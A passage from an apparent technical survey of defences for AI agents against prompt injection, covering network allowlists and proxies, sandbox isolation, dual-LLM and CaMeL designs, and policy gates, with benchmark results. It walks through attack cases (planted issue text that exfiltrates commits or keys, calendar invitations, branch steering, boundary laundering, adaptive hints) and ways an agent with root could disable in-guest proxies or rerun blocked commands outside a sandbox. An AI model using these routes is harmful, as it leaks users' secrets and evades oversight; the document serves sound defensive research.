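A domain filter compares the host name in each connection with the allowlist. It is easy to install because it doesn't need to decrypt traffic, but it allows every operation on a listed host. It also relies on the name the program supplies, so Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's local sandbox may be able to reach an unlisted host by giving a listed name.

To filter by method, the proxy has to decrypt the request, as a credential broker does. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web methods meant for reading. It also gives an example of an attack this would stop, in which an issue asks the agent to run a command, supposedly to reproduce a bug, and the command posts the latest commit to an outside server. A domain filter blocks this only if the server isn't on the allowlist, while a method filter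 blocks it either way because the command uses POST. Neither filter prevents a GET request with a secret in its address, which was how the cloud key leaked through the fetcher.

Codex's local proxy has a similar read-only mode. This mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't inspect traffic sent through a SOCKS5 tunnel (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*).

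A request's HTTP method only roughly indicates what the request does. Git uses POST even to download code, so a rule that allows only GET requests blocks an ordinary fetch. A path filter can distinguish downloads from pushes, because the address of a Git download ends in "git-upload-pack" and that of a push ends in "git-receive-pack". (The names describe the transfer from the server's side.) The firewall for Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's hosted coding agent, accepts rules that allow one folder of a website without allowing others.

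In cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's GitHub proxy limits API requests to attached repositories, as Claude Tag's relay does for Git, and rejects branch deletions. It also blocks GitHub's GraphQL interface, which disables the usual commands for issues and pull requests. Every GraphQL query goes to the same address, so a filter based on URL paths can't separate reads from writes, though Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for the block.

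Even a filter that checks the host, method and path may let data through to the wrong account. The upload to an attacker's account described earlier got through because Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs, and the request carried the attacker's key. In response, Anthropic added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session token issued to the virtual machine they come from. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because it opens every function at that host.

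Decryption also takes extra setup because each programming language has its own place for trusted certificates. simedw sets five variables so that common tools accept the proxy's certificate. If one is missing, some program reports a certificate error, and an agent may try to fix it by turning off certificate checking. That wouldn't necessarily get the agent past the proxy, but the insecure setting could end up in the code it delivers.

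### What survives if the agent takes over its sandbox

These filters work only if the agent can't change them. How hard it is to prevent changes depends on the isolation technology and on whether each filter runs inside or outside the isolated environment.

Operating-system sandboxes are the lightest kind. Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, Linux commands run in a separate network space with no outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. A sandboxed program, like one in an ordinary container, still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape.

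gVisor puts a layer of its own between the container and the host's kernel. It intercepts the program's requests to the operating system and handles most of them itself, so an attacker has to break gVisor before getting a limited view of the real kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a flaw there doesn't directly expose the host. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, since they depend on the quality of the hypervisor (the program that runs them) and of the simulated hardware. They needn't be slow, though. Firecracker, a hypervisor built for small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

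An agent that gains root (full administrative rights) inside a virtual machine can change the proxy variables, rewrite firewall rules stored there and stop any filter running there. It can't change a proxy on the host or create a network connection that the hypervisor doesn't provide. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product designed on the assumption that the agent can use root in its virtual machine at any time. All the agent's outgoing TCP connections, including ordinary web traffic, have to pass through a proxy on the host. Root inside a container is riskier because the container shares the host's kernel. simedw's design also requires that the container lack the right to administer networks or change the host's firewall.

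Cowork combines both kinds of control. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for its virtual machine, two of which operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if an agent had root. The proxy that checks session tokens runs inside the guest, so an agent with root could presumably disable it. Requests with an attacker's key would then pass any outer filter that checks only the host name. Anthropic put the proxy there because its own servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. That is a good reason not to run the check on Anthropic's servers, but the proxy could apparently run on the user's computer outside the virtual machine, where an agent with root in the guest couldn't reach it.

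An agent may be able to get around Claude Code's local sandbox without exploiting a flaw in it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. If the user has a standing rule that allows the command, such as one for curl, which sends web requests, the retry runs without a prompt. Administrators can turn these retries off.

### Online during set-up, offline afterwards

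A coding agent needs the network mostly to install libraries, and much of that can happen before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version first runs the developer's set-up script with full internet access and any secrets the script needs, such as a password for a private package registry. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. Developers using Cloudflare can do the same with a few lines of code that allow access to GitHub and the npm package registry, run the installation, and then block all web requests.

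In the notation used earlier, K and N now depend on time. The sandbox can save a secret and send it later, so preventing it from having secrets and network access at the same moment isn't enough. For any component c that the agent controls, and any times t₁ ≤ t₂, either K(c, t₁) or N(c, t₂) must be empty. The browse-first order that Meta suggests satisfies this rule, but the reverse order is unsafe unless someone wipes the sandbox in between. The set-up phase combines secrets with a network connection, which the rule permits because the developer's script is in control then.

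Packages often run their own code during installation, so a malicious library could steal the registry password before the agent starts. The agent can also influence a later set-up. If it adds a bad dependency and the developer merges the change, the next set-up will install that dependency with the network open.

Secrets can outlast set-up. Deleting a variable doesn't delete a copy that the set-up script wrote to a file. Claude Code's cloud service saves the disk after set-up, including any file that contains a password, and reuses it for about a week. Codex users can also expose a secret by entering it as an environment variable. According to *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026), environment variables stay available to the agent for the whole task, unlike values entered as secrets.

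In the running example, this method protects a registry password but not the cloud key, because the tests need both that key and a connection to the cloud provider while the agent is working.

### Current defaults

The main coding products start from quite different positions.

| Product | Network for the agent's commands by default | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | unrestricted by the sandbox, which is off; once on, it allows no hosts until someone approves them | file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox |
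| Claude Code, cloud | limited to package registries and other listed domains | GitHub, MCP connectors and hosts with stored secrets use separate routes |
| Codex, local | off | web search uses OpenAI's stored index of pages |
| Codex, cloud | off once the agent starts | set-up scripts have full access |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | limited to GitHub's hosts and a recommended list | the firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or set-up steps |

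Codex has the strictest defaults, but a user who turns on local network access without also turning on the network proxy lets commands connect anywhere. Cloud agents from Cursor, another coding product, have unrestricted internet access by default, according to Cursor's *Security & Network*, and run every command without asking for approval.

Claude Code's local sandbox is off by default, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without protection unless the user has set it to stop instead. When the sandbox is on, commands can still read nearly every file on the computer, including stored credentials unless someone has blocked access to them, so the network filter has to keep all of that data from being sent out. In the cloud version, storing a secret for a host also lets the agent send data to that host, even if the allowlist would have blocked it.

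The ready-made lists are also broad. Claude Code's cloud default has more than 100 entries, including every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can rent storage. Cursor warns users against a much narrower wildcard, covering Amazon storage in one region, because it would let a prompt-injected agent send data to anyone's storage there. Codex users who turn on internet access can choose a preset called "Common dependencies", and PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* reports that researchers have demonstrated data leaks through it. These lists save developers from failed installations, but a company with secrets in its sandbox would do better to write its own.

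### An allowlist for the coding agent

Suppose the project is written in JavaScript, its tests use one storage bucket in Amazon's cloud, and the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox. The agent can then do its work with access to only four groups of hosts.

| Entry | What the agent needs it for | What else it opens | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| github.com, api.github.com | reading the issue, fetching and pushing code | comments, new repositories and anything else the credential in a request permits | the agent can't read the issue or submit a fix |
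| registry.npmjs.org | installing libraries | installing malicious packages, and publishing packages | the agent can't add or update a library |
| nodejs.org | reading documentation | sending data in page addresses, which the site can log | the agent has to rely on what the model remembers |
| the exact address of the test bucket | running the storage tests | reading, changing or deleting whatever the key permits in that bucket | the storage tests fail |

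The attacker's diagnostics address isn't on the list, so the proxy blocks the request prompted by the planted sentence. The developer may also see a warning. For example, GitHub's Copilot agent adds one to the pull request, with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

The company can then narrow each entry. Allowing only GET requests to the package registry stops the agent from publishing, but also blocks npm's security audit, which sends a list of the project's libraries in a POST request. Installing everything during set-up makes the registry entry unnecessary, although the developer then has to repeat set-up whenever the fix needs a new library. A copy of the documentation inside the sandbox replaces the third entry. For the bucket, the company can move the storage tests into a separate program that holds the key and reports only which tests passed.

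Whoever writes the list also has to know how the product matches entries. In Copilot's firewall, an entry for a domain includes its subdomains. In Codex, a plain entry matches only that exact host, and one that starts with "*." matches the subdomains but not the domain itself. In Claude Code's local sandbox, an entry without a port number allows every port on the host.

GitHub is the one entry that the company can't remove, because the agent needs it to do its job. Cursor's strictest setting still allows access to code-hosting services, and the lowest access level in *Internet Access*, a guide to the coding agent Kiro, still permits cloning repositories and opening pull requests. The company can limit the agent to a few operations on one repository, but the agent still has to write its fix where other people can read it, and that fix can include anything the agent has read in the sandbox.

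## Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that acts

Network filters and credential brokers can't detect whether the developer or the customer's planted sentence determined what the coding agent sends. This limitation matters for any agent that must both read private data and send something out, such as an email assistant. Some designs therefore have one model read untrusted text and another choose the actions, which limits how the text can influence the agent's decisions.

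### Two models and a program between them

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the basic version of this separation. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumed it could "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program, which later papers call the orchestrator, runs the tools and carries data between the models.

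Suppose a user asks her assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe, a task that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use as an example. Under Willison's scheme it would run like this:

1. The orchestrator passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model replies with a call that reads today's calendar and stores the result as $VAR1.
3. The orchestrator reads the calendar and stores the entries. It tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 now exists.
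4. The privileged model asks for a short message based on $VAR1. The orchestrator gives the actual entries to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model calls the email tool with John Doe's address and $VAR2 as the body. The orchestrator inserts the real text as it sends the email.

Anyone can put text in the user's calendar by sending her an invitation. If an invitation contains an instruction to forward her mail to an attacker, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no email tool. The privileged model can send email but receives only the names of the variables. So the assistant still reads the calendar, writes one message and sends it to John Doe.

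Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of several fixed categories. The orchestrator can then check that the answer is one of those categories and show it to the privileged model. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the design.

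### What an injection can still change

The attacker can't add an action, but he can change the message because the quarantined model writes the body of the email. A planted invitation can put a false schedule or a request to approve a payment in the email to John Doe.

The message can also leak secrets. Suppose the user wants to use information from her recent mail to answer an email from the attacker. The quarantined model reads the attacker's text and her private mail together, and its answer goes to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a planted instruction could make the model hide extra private data in the reply as non-printing characters, which the user wouldn't see even if she checked it. This design satisfies the separation rule, because the quarantined model has no direct route out, but it fails the path condition, because a compromised component that holds secrets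 determines what the email tool sends.

An injection can sometimes change the recipient too. Researchers at Google DeepMind described a user who asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so a sentence planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out exactly the planned actions, but sends the document to the attacker.

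Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including Willison's, that leave untrusted text different amounts of influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan then execute | the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | the contents of the planned calls |
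| Map-reduce | a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | the answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | the privileged model handles untrusted data only as named variables | the values of the variables |
| Code then execute | the privileged model writes its whole plan as a program | the values, and which branch of the program runs |
| Context minimisation | the system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | whatever an earlier step took from the request |

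The last pattern is for cases where the user may be the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount. The researchers recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### A plan in code and labels on the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) tackles the problem of Bob's address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python before anything reads the untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, although they work differently from Hardy's. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against a policy.

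Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the rules for such labels. If a value z comes from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

An email may carry data d to a set of recipients R if every recipient may read it, that is, if R ⊆ readers(d).

Suppose Ana makes the request about Bob. Ana, Bob and Carol may read the meeting notes, while Ana, Bob and Dev may read the document. The plan then produces these labels:

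| Step in the plan | Result | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | the meeting notes | no | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| Extract the document's name | a file name | no | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| Extract Bob's address | an email address | no | Ana, Bob, Carol |
| Fetch the file | the document | no | Ana, Bob |

Carol is excluded at the last step because she isn't allowed to read the document, and Dev is excluded because the choice of file depended on notes he isn't allowed to read.

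If the extracted address is Bob's, the interpreter sends the email without asking Ana, since Bob is a permitted reader. If a planted sentence has replaced the address with the attacker's, the interpreter blocks the email or asks Ana to approve it, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader. The attacker could still change the file name and make Bob receive the wrong document, but only one that he is allowed to read.

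Kolluri and colleagues also allow an email to someone outside the list of readers if only trusted information led to the tool call. Ana can then send her schedule to a boss who has no access to her calendar, because she named him herself. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell for agents, uses the same two rules. The policy's writer must still decide which arguments have to be trusted. If the policy requires only the recipient to be trusted, a planted calendar entry can still change the body of the email.

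Named variables keep the planning model from reading the data. This avoids much of an earlier objection to tracking sensitive data, which was that everything a model writes after reading a secret might depend on it. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, does let the planning model read a variable's contents. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES keeps a combined label for everything the planner has read and checks each tool call against that label. Once the planner has read an untrusted email, actions that require a trusted context need human approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that it is hard to decide how finely to label what a model has read, because the model processes text from all its sources as a single stream.

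CaMeL also has a privacy benefit. The planning model never sees the results of tool calls, so a company can use a cloud model to plan and a small local model to read private data. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can, since he still struggles with Amazon's permission system after two decades of working on application security. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a way to check a whole plan against such policies before the plan runs.

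### Letting numbers and fixed choices through

CaMeL suits tasks that a model can plan without knowing what the data contains. The coding agent's task isn't one of them, because the privileged model can't plan a fix for a bug it knows nothing about. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. Its quarantined model may send the privileged model whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, but not free text.

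The attacker can't write an instruction because he can't supply any words. He can choose an entry from the list, but the developer has already checked every entry. Numbers are slightly less safe because a long series could encode a sentence, so the researchers limit the length of lists. A single very large number could also encode a sentence, so it makes sense to limit the range of each number too.

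The researchers built a bug-fixing agent much like the one in the running example. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns a category of bug, the expected size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role chosen from a list. A second agent, which hasn't seen the bug report, uses this information to write three possible repair plans in ordinary language. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one, so the report can influence which plan is chosen without adding any text to it. The privileged agent then writes the fix on a clean copy of the code.

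With this arrangement, the customer's planted sentence could point the privileged agent to the wrong lines but couldn't tell it to post the cloud key. The quarantined agent is still dangerous because it runs shell commands on the code. The researchers argue that an attack on it does no harm, but this holds only if its sandbox has no network access. Otherwise, the agent could send out the private code.

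In a test on 180 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, planted instructions succeeded in 98.9% of cases against an ordinary agent using GPT-5.2 and in none against the protected agent. With the protection, the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. The researchers attribute this drop to losing the bug reporters' explanations, which often matter for the repair.

Two other tasks worked as well with the separation as without it. A shopping agent received each customer review as two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. A calendar agent received a correspondent's suggested meeting times as choices from a fixed set of slots. Both agents needed only a few facts, of a kind the developer could foresee.

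The method fits poorly when the wording matters, as in an open-ended question, or when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Even for a suitable task, someone has to design the list of permitted values, and the list for bug fixing took considerable testing. False information also gets through. An attacker can write a review that earns a product a low score, though he can't order the shopping agent to reject it. The agent uses the median score, which limits the effect of any one review.

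### How much security costs in completed tasks

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the reading model could send nothing to the acting model. On 232 SWE-bench bugs with planted attacks, the agent resisted every attack but fixed no bugs, because the acting model, which wrote the code, had no information about what was wrong. In a second version, the reading model could send a hint of up to 100 characters before each action. It could see what the acting model had done so far, so the hint only had to supply what was missing. This version fixed about as many bugs as an unprotected agent, at roughly twice the cost.

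The same researchers also tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with instructions planted in tool results. The table compares each protected agent with an ordinary one.

| Protected agent | Benchmark and model | Attack success, ordinary → protected | Tasks completed, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted types (Jacob and colleagues) | SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
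| Restricted types (Jacob and colleagues) | WebShop (shopping), GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Restricted types (Jacob and colleagues) | simulated calendars, GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| No messages (Hu and colleagues) | SWE-bench with attacks, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% |
| 100-character hints (Hu and colleagues) | SWE-bench with attacks, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 62.5% |
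| CaMeL (Hu and colleagues) | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| 200-character hints (Hu and colleagues) | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |

CaMeL's completion rate is slightly understated here because Hu and colleagues let its planner try only three times instead of ten. They put the rate with ten tries at about 35%.

Attackers can adapt to the hints, which weakens what otherwise looks like the best compromise. Hu and colleagues used a model to search for short hints that might cause the acting model to delete a file or write a secret code into a new one. They then added a sentence to the bug report asking the reading model to copy out one of these hints, which it did every time in a separate test. In full runs, the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%), even though a detector screened the hints and the acting model was warned not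 to trust them. When the researchers repeated each of those 11 cases five times, the attack never succeeded, so chance played a large part. But someone with access to a customer web form can keep trying, and a hundred characters is enough for a short command and an address. Jacob and colleagues' restricted types don't depend on the acting model to reject malicious instructions, so they are worth some loss in completed tasks when the secrets are valuable.

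*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) introduces ELBA, a system that lets a sub-agent call tools but uses labels to restrict it once it has read untrusted data. In the paper's tests, ELBA and CaMeL both resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks, even with the policy checks switched off. The result supports separating the two models, but it provides little evidence about whether the labels work, since the attacks failed without them.

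Newer models have narrowed the gap on such benchmarks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested five models without CaMeL. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. The paper cautions that AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt, and that large competitions have found successful attacks on every leading model. CaMeL also reduces task completion less with strong models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

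Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates may also make these systems look worse than they are, because an ordinary agent often needs a person to approve its actions. They counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their version of FIDES in which the planner knows the policies, finished 59.1%. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments and vote on simulated websites, attacks hijacked ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia blocked all of these attacks and never needed approval.

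Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving each item. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user doesn't notice, the user approves that too.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are the hardest to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected version solved 28.4% on the first try and 56.9% within five tries.

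An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. They tried two defences, checking the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but neither stopped the attack reliably. Labels were little help, because a policy can't determine what a click will do from its coordinates.

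### Trusting a sub-agent's summary

Many systems have a main agent that gives jobs to sub-agents and reads their reports. In the running example, a sub-agent could read the issue and report that the fix requires posting the machine's settings to a diagnostics address. The main agent might give this report more weight than the customer's own paragraph, because it comes from inside the system and no longer mentions the web form. Willison warned in 2023 that a model may repeat an injection it reads, so its output is as dangerous as the original text.

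Peters-Gill and colleagues showed a similar failure with three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies turned off. The user asked the main agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent returned the records as a variable, and the main agent had a quarantined model summarise them, so neither agent's plan changed. But the main agent inserted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

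The researchers call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can happen in any system with a main agent, at least one sub-agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, if users can ask each agent to combine its tools freely. In such a system, some request will let the untrusted data change the system's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself. The data can also travel upwards, when a sub-agent returns it to the main agent and the main agent includes it in its next instruction.

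Their remedy is to send each sub-agent a message and a separate set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the summary must be passed as a variable, which the sub-agent's privileged model can't read. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the remedy. On AssetOpsBench, the remedy reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

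Rewriting text does remove many injections. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) collected 649 malicious emails that had all worked against a single agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. When one agent read the emails and another acted, only two (0.31%) still worked. When the information was put into a structured format without separating the agents, 14.18% still worked, and using both measures together stopped them all. But the emails were written to fool a single agent. An attacker who knew about the second agent could write one that survives the summary, much as Hu and colleagues did with their hints.

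None of these experiments measures how much more often a model obeys an instruction in a sub-agent's report than the same instruction in a raw email. Even without that measurement, a designer can label the report as untrusted whenever the sub-agent has read untrusted text.

### What the guarantee assumes

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add an action to the plan, but FIDES doesn't, because its planner may read untrusted data and then choose new actions. Both systems block any tool call that would break the policy, unless a person approves it. Kolluri and colleagues note that these guarantees assume a trustworthy user, planning model and tools, as well as correct data labels and policies. The guarantees fail in the case of the phished employee described earlier, because the malicious instructions reach the privileged model as the user's own request. They also fail if an attacker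 plants instructions in a tool's description.

The program that tracks the labels must also be correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* identified a gap in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a plan sets a value to 0 and changes it to 1 only if an email mentions a merger. If the email doesn't, the value stays 0 and keeps its trusted label, even though it reveals that the email doesn't mention a merger. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their own version has the same gap.

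The labels help only partly when the planning model itself makes mistakes or pursues its own goals. If the agents that published internal screenshots had read only trusted data, the rule that lets Ana write to her boss would have allowed the uploads too. A stricter rule, under which only permitted readers may ever receive the data, would have blocked the uploads, but it would also have stopped Ana from sending her schedule until someone gave her boss access to her calendar.

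## Leaving privileged actions to a separate program

CaMeL's interpreter checks every tool call before it runs. The interpreter is therefore a policy gate, a program outside the model that decides whether a proposed action may go ahead. A gate doesn't need labels or a plan written in advance, so it also suits the coding agent. The agent proposes an action, such as opening a pull request. If the gate accepts it, another program, which holds the credential, carries it out.

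In this design, the agent only fills in a form, and a separate program that holds the key writes the request, whereas with a credential broker the agent writes the whole request and the broker adds the key.

### OpenSSH's monitor

This division of labour comes from ordinary server software. OpenSSH is a program for logging in to other machines over a network. Its server accepts connections from strangers, but it needs root privileges throughout a session, for example to sign with the machine's private key and to open terminals. When one process did all of this, a mistake in the code that reads network data could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

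Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described how they split the server. A child process without privileges handles the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused account, and its file system is a single empty directory that it can't write to. Its parent, the monitor, keeps root and answers a short list of requests. A password login goes roughly like this:

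1. The child asks the monitor for the numbers it needs to agree on an encryption key with the user's computer. It may ask only once.
2. The child asks the monitor to sign the exchange with the machine's private key. The monitor returns a signature and keeps the key.
3. The child passes on the user's name, and the monitor answers whether that user may log in.
4. The child passes on the password, and the monitor checks it.
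5. If the password is right, the monitor collects the child's data, waits for it to exit and starts a new child with that user's ordinary privileges.

The monitor tracks the current step and shuts down if the child requests something that doesn't belong to that step. Because the monitor checks the password itself, an attacker who controls the child can't log in by falsely reporting that the login succeeded.

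After the split, about 75% of OpenSSH's own code ran without privileges, or 67.7% counting the libraries it uses. If programming mistakes occur evenly throughout the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker root. Provos and colleagues also examined five known flaws, some of which were discovered only after they had built the monitor. Each could have given an attacker root on the old server, and the new design prevented this in all five cases. One flaw was in zlib, an outside compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code would have found it.

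Separating the privileged code in OpenSSH required changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory. Even with it, an attacker who controls the child process can open connections to other machines on the local network.

Web browsers use a similar division. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, interprets web pages in sandboxed processes that can access the user's files only through a more privileged process.

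Requests are harder to check for an agent's gate than for OpenSSH's monitor. The SSH protocol fixes the order of login steps in advance, and the monitor can compare a password with its records. An agent's gate has no protocol specifying which comment a coding agent should post, and no database showing whether the developer wanted it.

### GitHub's read-only agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the service that the GitLost attack targeted, applies the OpenSSH idea to agents. It runs on GitHub Actions, which carries out automated jobs for a repository. All programs in an ordinary job can read the same settings and keys. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that this shared access is too dangerous for an agent, which GitHub assumes will try to read, write and send things it shouldn't. The agent therefore runs in its own container behind a firewall, while separate containers hold the keys for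 the model and for MCP tools. The agent's GitHub permissions let it read but not write.

Suppose the coding agent from the running example works there and wants to open a pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and GitHub's *Security Architecture* describe what happens:

1. The agent calls a tool for creating pull requests. The server behind the tool checks that the call has the right form and adds it to a file. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
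2. The agent finishes, and the workflow uploads the file. A second AI agent, which has no write permission, examines the proposed actions and code for leaked secrets and malicious changes. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
3. A separate job with write permission downloads the file. It checks the form of each request and counts the requests, since the workflow's author may have allowed, say, three pull requests per run. It removes unsafe content and links to unapproved sites, and it compares the target repository with a list.
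4. The job calls GitHub's API. A job that creates issues has permission to write issues but not pull requests.

Since the agent has stopped before the main checks begin, it can't change a request that has passed or try new wordings until one gets through. The drawback is that the agent never sees the results of its own writes. To create an issue and then refer to it, the agent has to use a temporary name, which the later job replaces with the real issue number.

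The agent no longer has write access, but it still composes the text that the write job publishes. This design fails the path condition unless the checks stop every secret. GitHub rates its masking of registered secrets as highly effective but its search for strings that look like credentials as only moderately effective, and it warns that disguised credentials may get past both. The search can also miss private source code, which doesn't look like a credential.

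GitLost shows that checking the form of an agent's output can do little about this. By default, the write job posts a comment on the issue that started the workflow, so the agent can't choose another destination. But Noma's researchers had opened that issue. If the stolen file went through this pipeline, as comments normally do in this product, the write job received one well-formed comment for the correct issue. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration, and an agent that answers public issues does seem to have little reason to access private repositories. Still, a product meant to contain hijacked agents should make that mistake difficult.

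GitHub had announced in March, four months before Noma's disclosure, that it would add rules based on whether a repository is public or private. By October, the specification included a rule that stops private workflows from writing to public places unless their author makes an exception. A strict mode rejects such exceptions. GitLost started from an issue in a public repository, so it isn't clear that a rule for private workflows would have stopped the attack.

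The separation also has gaps. GitHub lets authors give a workflow direct write permission when strict mode is off, which bypasses the write job. The specification is also inconsistent about the tool server that runs beside the agent. Its diagram shows this server with no access to GitHub's API, but its list of threats describes the server holding a GitHub token and pushing code from a folder the agent can alter.

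### How much a gate stops

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much each part of such a design contributes. Jing, an independent researcher, built a Windows system with four roles. A planner drafts actions, a gate checks them against 17 rules, an executor runs the approved ones, and an auditor reviews the log. The planner can submit an ordinary shell command or a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list and gives full file paths and arguments. The gate can allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person.

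The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 are ordinary tasks, such as editing files in the workspace.
- 74 are openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files.
- 122 disguise a dangerous operation, for example by writing a path in an unusual way.
- 31 tamper with an action or its approval after the gate has decided.
- 32 break part of the system, for example by removing the policy file, to see whether it then refuses to act.

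Jing ran eight variants of the system. The comparison of attack rates mainly uses the five variants in the table. It excludes five disguised commands that Windows would have rejected anyway, which leaves 117.

| Variant | Disguised attacks allowed | Openly dangerous actions allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Rules that examine the command's text | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
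| Full gate, with structured requests and an audit log | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of each file before it runs | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

A variant that accepted only structured requests allowed 4 of the 18 attacks that could take that form, too few for a fair comparison.

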